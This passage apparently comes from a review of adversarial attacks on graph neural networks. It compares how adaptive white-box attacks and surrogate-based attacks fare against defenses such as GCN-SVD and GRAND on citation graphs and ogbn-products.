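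This seems to contradict the 40 percent drop, but the two groups tested the defenses differently. A standard attack run on a defended network doesn't necessarily exploit the defense's weak point. For example, the gradients of a truncated SVD are unstable, so they may guide a standard attack on GCN-SVD poorly. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to deal with such problems separately for each defense, and they warn that an unmodified PGD attack may be weak.

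Some of the 40 percent probably comes from access to the network rather than knowledge of the defense, since access also helps against undefended networks. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* reports tests on Cora-ML with a budget equal to the target's degree. PR-BCD, attacking an undefended GCN directly, misled it on 96 percent of targets, while SGA, which relies on a surrogate, succeeded on 82 percent. Comparing a filter's score under surrogate attacks with its score under white-box attacks therefore mixes the effect of access with the effect of knowing the defense. The comparison with the tuned GCN doesn't have this problem, because the attacker had full access to that network too.

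The accuracy measured after an attack is only an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst possible attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues think this bound is tighter for the undefended GCN than for the defenses, because many researchers have spent years developing attacks on GCNs. If so, the filters compare even less well with the GCN than the results suggest.

The settings also differed from those in the original papers. Mujkanovic and colleagues used rank 50 for GCN-SVD and truncated only the adjacency matrix, while Entezari and colleagues used rank 10 and truncated the features as well. Rank 10 leaves an attacker fewer hubs to link to, but it also removes more of the genuine citations that could outweigh a false one. Using rank 10 would probably not have made the defense effective, though none of these studies tested it.

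Most of the evidence comes from two citation graphs with fewer than 2,500 papers each, and the results differed between them. GRAND, for instance, was a better choice on CiteSeer than on Cora. Larger graphs may be harder to defend. On ogbn-products, *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* reports that changing about 2 percent of the edges lowered accuracy to below 60 percent, roughly what a network that ignores the edges achieves. That attack used a surrogate model, and the attacked networks had no filter.
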